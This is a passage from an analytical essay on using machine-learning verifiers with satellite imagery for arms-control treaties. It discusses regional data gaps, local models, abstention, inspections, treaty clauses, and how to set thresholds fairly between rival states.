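A hundred pixels per class helped noticeably, but increasing that to a thousand added almost nothing. The proportion of local to mainland data also mattered. With ten local pixels per class, adding the entire mainland dataset gave a score of 20.1, worse than the 22.1 from the local pixels alone. A large number of examples from state A could similarly outweigh a few from state B. Giving rare classes extra weight did not make up for a lack of data. Weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency lowered the score of every model tested by 4.0 to 8.8 points.

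Pretraining on rough labels can reduce the number of careful ones needed. *Label-Efficient School Detection from Aerial Imagery via Weakly Supervised Pretraining and Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, after such pretraining, training on 50 to 100 hand-labeled images gave results comparable to training on 443. Written descriptions of a country's facilities may also help, since they did in the *Aperture* tests when combined with closer views.

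Whether improving a verifier in state B makes it worse in state A can depend on how developers add the new data. Luostari, Korpi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Site Transfer and Spatial Forgetting in OTA-Trained Neural Receivers*, trained radio receivers on about 28,000 measurements from seven sites, then added 1,000 from an industrial area. Mixing the new data in from the start improved sensitivity there by 0.29 decibels at the stricter of two error targets, with no measurable loss at the other sites. Training first on the seven sites and then only on the new one improved sensitivity there by 0.47 decibels but reduced it by 0.11 at the other sites. Radio signals are very different from satellite images, but a treaty could easily require developers to train on both states' data together and then test the new model in both.

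Local examples also need to include violations. If A's training examples include violations and B's are all compliant, the model may learn that sites resembling B's are probably compliant. It would then raise fewer false alarms in B but miss more violations there. An audit of only compliant sites would show an improvement because it can't detect missed violations.

### A model for one place

Another option is to train a separate model for B. Rolf, Gordon and colleagues (2024) did this in *Contrasting local and global modeling with machine learning and satellite data* to estimate tree heights in a game reserve in Mozambique. They measured the true heights by flying a drone with a laser scanner over 24 sites, which took about a day per site. They trained each model on 12 of the sites, used six more to choose its settings, and tested it on the other six.

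| Model | Typical error in tree height |
|---|---|
| Four published global maps | 2.43 to 4.51 meters |
| Best global model, adapted with local data | 1.98 meters |
| Small model trained only on local data | 1.64 meters |

The three global maps with comparable figures had larger errors worldwide than in the reserve, so the reserve was not an unusually hard place for the global maps. Newer maps weren't always better there. Training the small model on three sites instead of 12 increased its error by about 0.25 meters, but its error was still slightly lower than the adapted global model's.

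Rolf and colleagues expect their local models to "perform terribly across the globe", which wouldn't matter for a verifier used only in B. But their result covers one task in one reserve, where drones had collected the ground-truth data. A rival couldn't fly drones over a closed missile base for 12 days to collect similar data.

A small model can also do well across regions. *Auditing GeoFM Evaluation for Field-Extent Segmentation* (2026) tested models that map farm fields in six regions and found that a small network trained from scratch ranked pixels better in unfamiliar regions than large pretrained models did. In Kenya, where only about 0.1% of labeled pixels were fields, the large models' scores that depended on a threshold collapsed after training. Treaty violations may be just as rare, so a verifier could rank sites fairly well and still have a useless threshold.

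### Letting the verifier decline to answer

A verifier could pass uncertain cases to people, for example by declining to judge any case that scores within 0.5 of the threshold. However, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that this approach can widen gaps between groups and even lower accuracy for some of them.

| | Miss rate when it judges every case | Miss rate among violations it judges | Violations passed to people |
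|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 19.6% | 12.1% | 27% |
| B, violations harder to see | 55.8% | 58.2% | 38% |

When the verifier declines to answer borderline cases, it becomes more accurate on A's violations and slightly less accurate on B's. Most of B's violations score below the threshold, so dropping the borderline cases removes a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones. The paper found that declining to answer helped every group once training had made their accuracies similar, which suggests fixing the gap before letting the verifier decline.

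People may still catch the violations that the verifier passes to them, so total misses can fall in both states. Each state would also have about 108 innocent sites in the borderline range.

The range doesn't have to be the same everywhere. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) describes a model that outputs a set of possible labels for a satellite image, with larger sets for regions where it is less accurate. The sets contained the right label 88.6% of the time, and their median size was about seven labels out of 62. A verifier has only two possible answers, so in uncertain cases it would output "either" and a person would take over. The parties could then count how often this happened for each state. They would need to cap this number, because otherwise B could make its sites look strange enough to overwhelm the reviewers.

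### Reviewers and inspectors

Teams of analysts from both states could do the reviewing. An analyst from B may know that its bakeries have tall fences too, and one from A has less reason to explain away a suspicious site there. The analysts should record their judgments separately before discussing them. The argument for such teams rests mostly on common sense, and the teams could deadlock on every important case.

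Reviewing flags before acting on them allows a lower threshold for B without accusing B more often. At a threshold of 0.645, the verifier misses 19.6% of B's hard-to-see violations and wrongly flags 254 compliant sites, but the review team can keep those flags internal until someone has looked at better images. This works only if the reviewers can detect something the model can't.

Inspectors can catch more missed violations if they use the verifier's scores to choose which unflagged sites to visit. At the original threshold, B has 942 unflagged sites, about 11 of them violations. Visiting 100 of these sites at random would find about one violation and lower the miss rate to about 50%. Visiting the 100 with the highest scores would find about five and lower it to about 33%. In the simple deterrence model, a 50% miss rate deters cheating only if the gain from cheating is smaller than the penalty,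 while a 33% miss rate deters it even if the gain is up to about twice the penalty. Some visits should still be random, because B may have found a way to disguise violations so that they score very low.

Rivals would probably allow far fewer than a hundred visits, since the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a number between three and seven. Most of the extra checking would have to use closer images, and inspectors would visit only the few sites that still looked suspicious.

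### What the treaty could say

The parties should agree on the consequences of a gap before an audit finds one, because afterwards each will know which rule favors it. The clauses might look like this, applied separately to each type of facility:

| Audit result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Gap within the agreed margin | An alarm entitles the rival to request an inspection |
| Too few cases to tell | An alarm entitles the rival only to an explanation, and the parties collect more cases |
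| False-alarm rate above the limit | Alarms have no legal effect until a corrected verifier passes a new audit |
| Miss rate above the limit | The verifier stays in use and the rival gets extra inspections |

Suspending the verifier makes sense if the gap is in false alarms, but not if it is in misses. A verifier that misses 11 of B's 20 violations still catches nine, and suspending it would let all 20 through. Suspension would also reward B for making its sites harder to read, while extra inspections would give B a reason to make them easier to read.

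A clause could also require consultation before any public accusation. Baker counts one allegation of secret, serious cheating, and it ended with the United States withdrawing from the INF Treaty. If one accusation can end a treaty, B should have a chance to explain a flagged site first. B could use the time to remove evidence, so the consultation needs a short deadline and A should save its images beforehand.

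### Can two states have different thresholds?

Many governments would dislike a treaty that openly gave B a higher threshold, because the same score would raise an alarm in A but not in B, which looks like a double standard. Critics in A would say their diplomats had agreed to ignore evidence against a rival. B would also have a reason to ask for a larger correction every year.

A shared threshold can also treat states unequally. If B's fences add 0.5 to every score there, the same score is weaker evidence in B than in A, and B gets 124 false alarms to A's 49.

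For a score shift, I think the reply is right, provided that the scores of both compliant sites and violations have shifted. The treaty could avoid some of the political trouble by setting a rule instead of two numbers. For example, each state's threshold could be the score that 5% of its compliant sites exceeded in the latest audit. Nuclear accounting already works this way. The parties could also subtract the shift from B's scores and keep one threshold, which gives the same result but is easier to defend in a parliament.

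The objection is stronger when the verifier has become worse at telling violations from permitted activity in B's data. Equalizing the miss rates would then give an honest B about five times as many false alarms as A. That may be fair if B disguised its plants on purpose, but it is unfair if the soil makes violations harder to detect. In that case, reviewers should check the extra alarms before anyone asks B to explain them.

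### Who should bear the remaining uncertainty?

The parties will never know a shift exactly. With about 190 compliant sites in each state, the 95% interval around an estimate of 0.5 runs from about 0.3 to 0.7. If the true shift is 0.5, the choice within that interval has these effects:

| Correction for B | False-alarm rate in B | Miss rate in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.4% | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.0% | 19.6% |
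| 0.7 | 3.3% | 25.6% |

The low correction protects A, and the high one protects B. The American choice of 1977 was like the low correction, in that it protected the United States at the Soviet Union's expense.

Courts usually give the accused the benefit of the doubt, and a false accusation can bring down a treaty. But a missed violation may endanger the accused state's rival, and the accused state often controls the information that would settle the matter. Always favoring one side would also reward bad behavior. If B always got the benefit of the doubt, it would gain by refusing to supply test cases. If A always got it, A would gain by keeping its verifier crude, and could cite its own poor measurements as grounds for suspicion, as an American official did in 1988.

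A better rule would resolve the uncertainty against whichever state could have reduced it. If B won't provide labeled sites or allow staged violations, the parties use the low correction. If A won't let auditors test its model, they use the high one. If both have cooperated and uncertainty remains, they use the middle estimate, and A may respond to an alarm close to the threshold with questions but not with an accusation.
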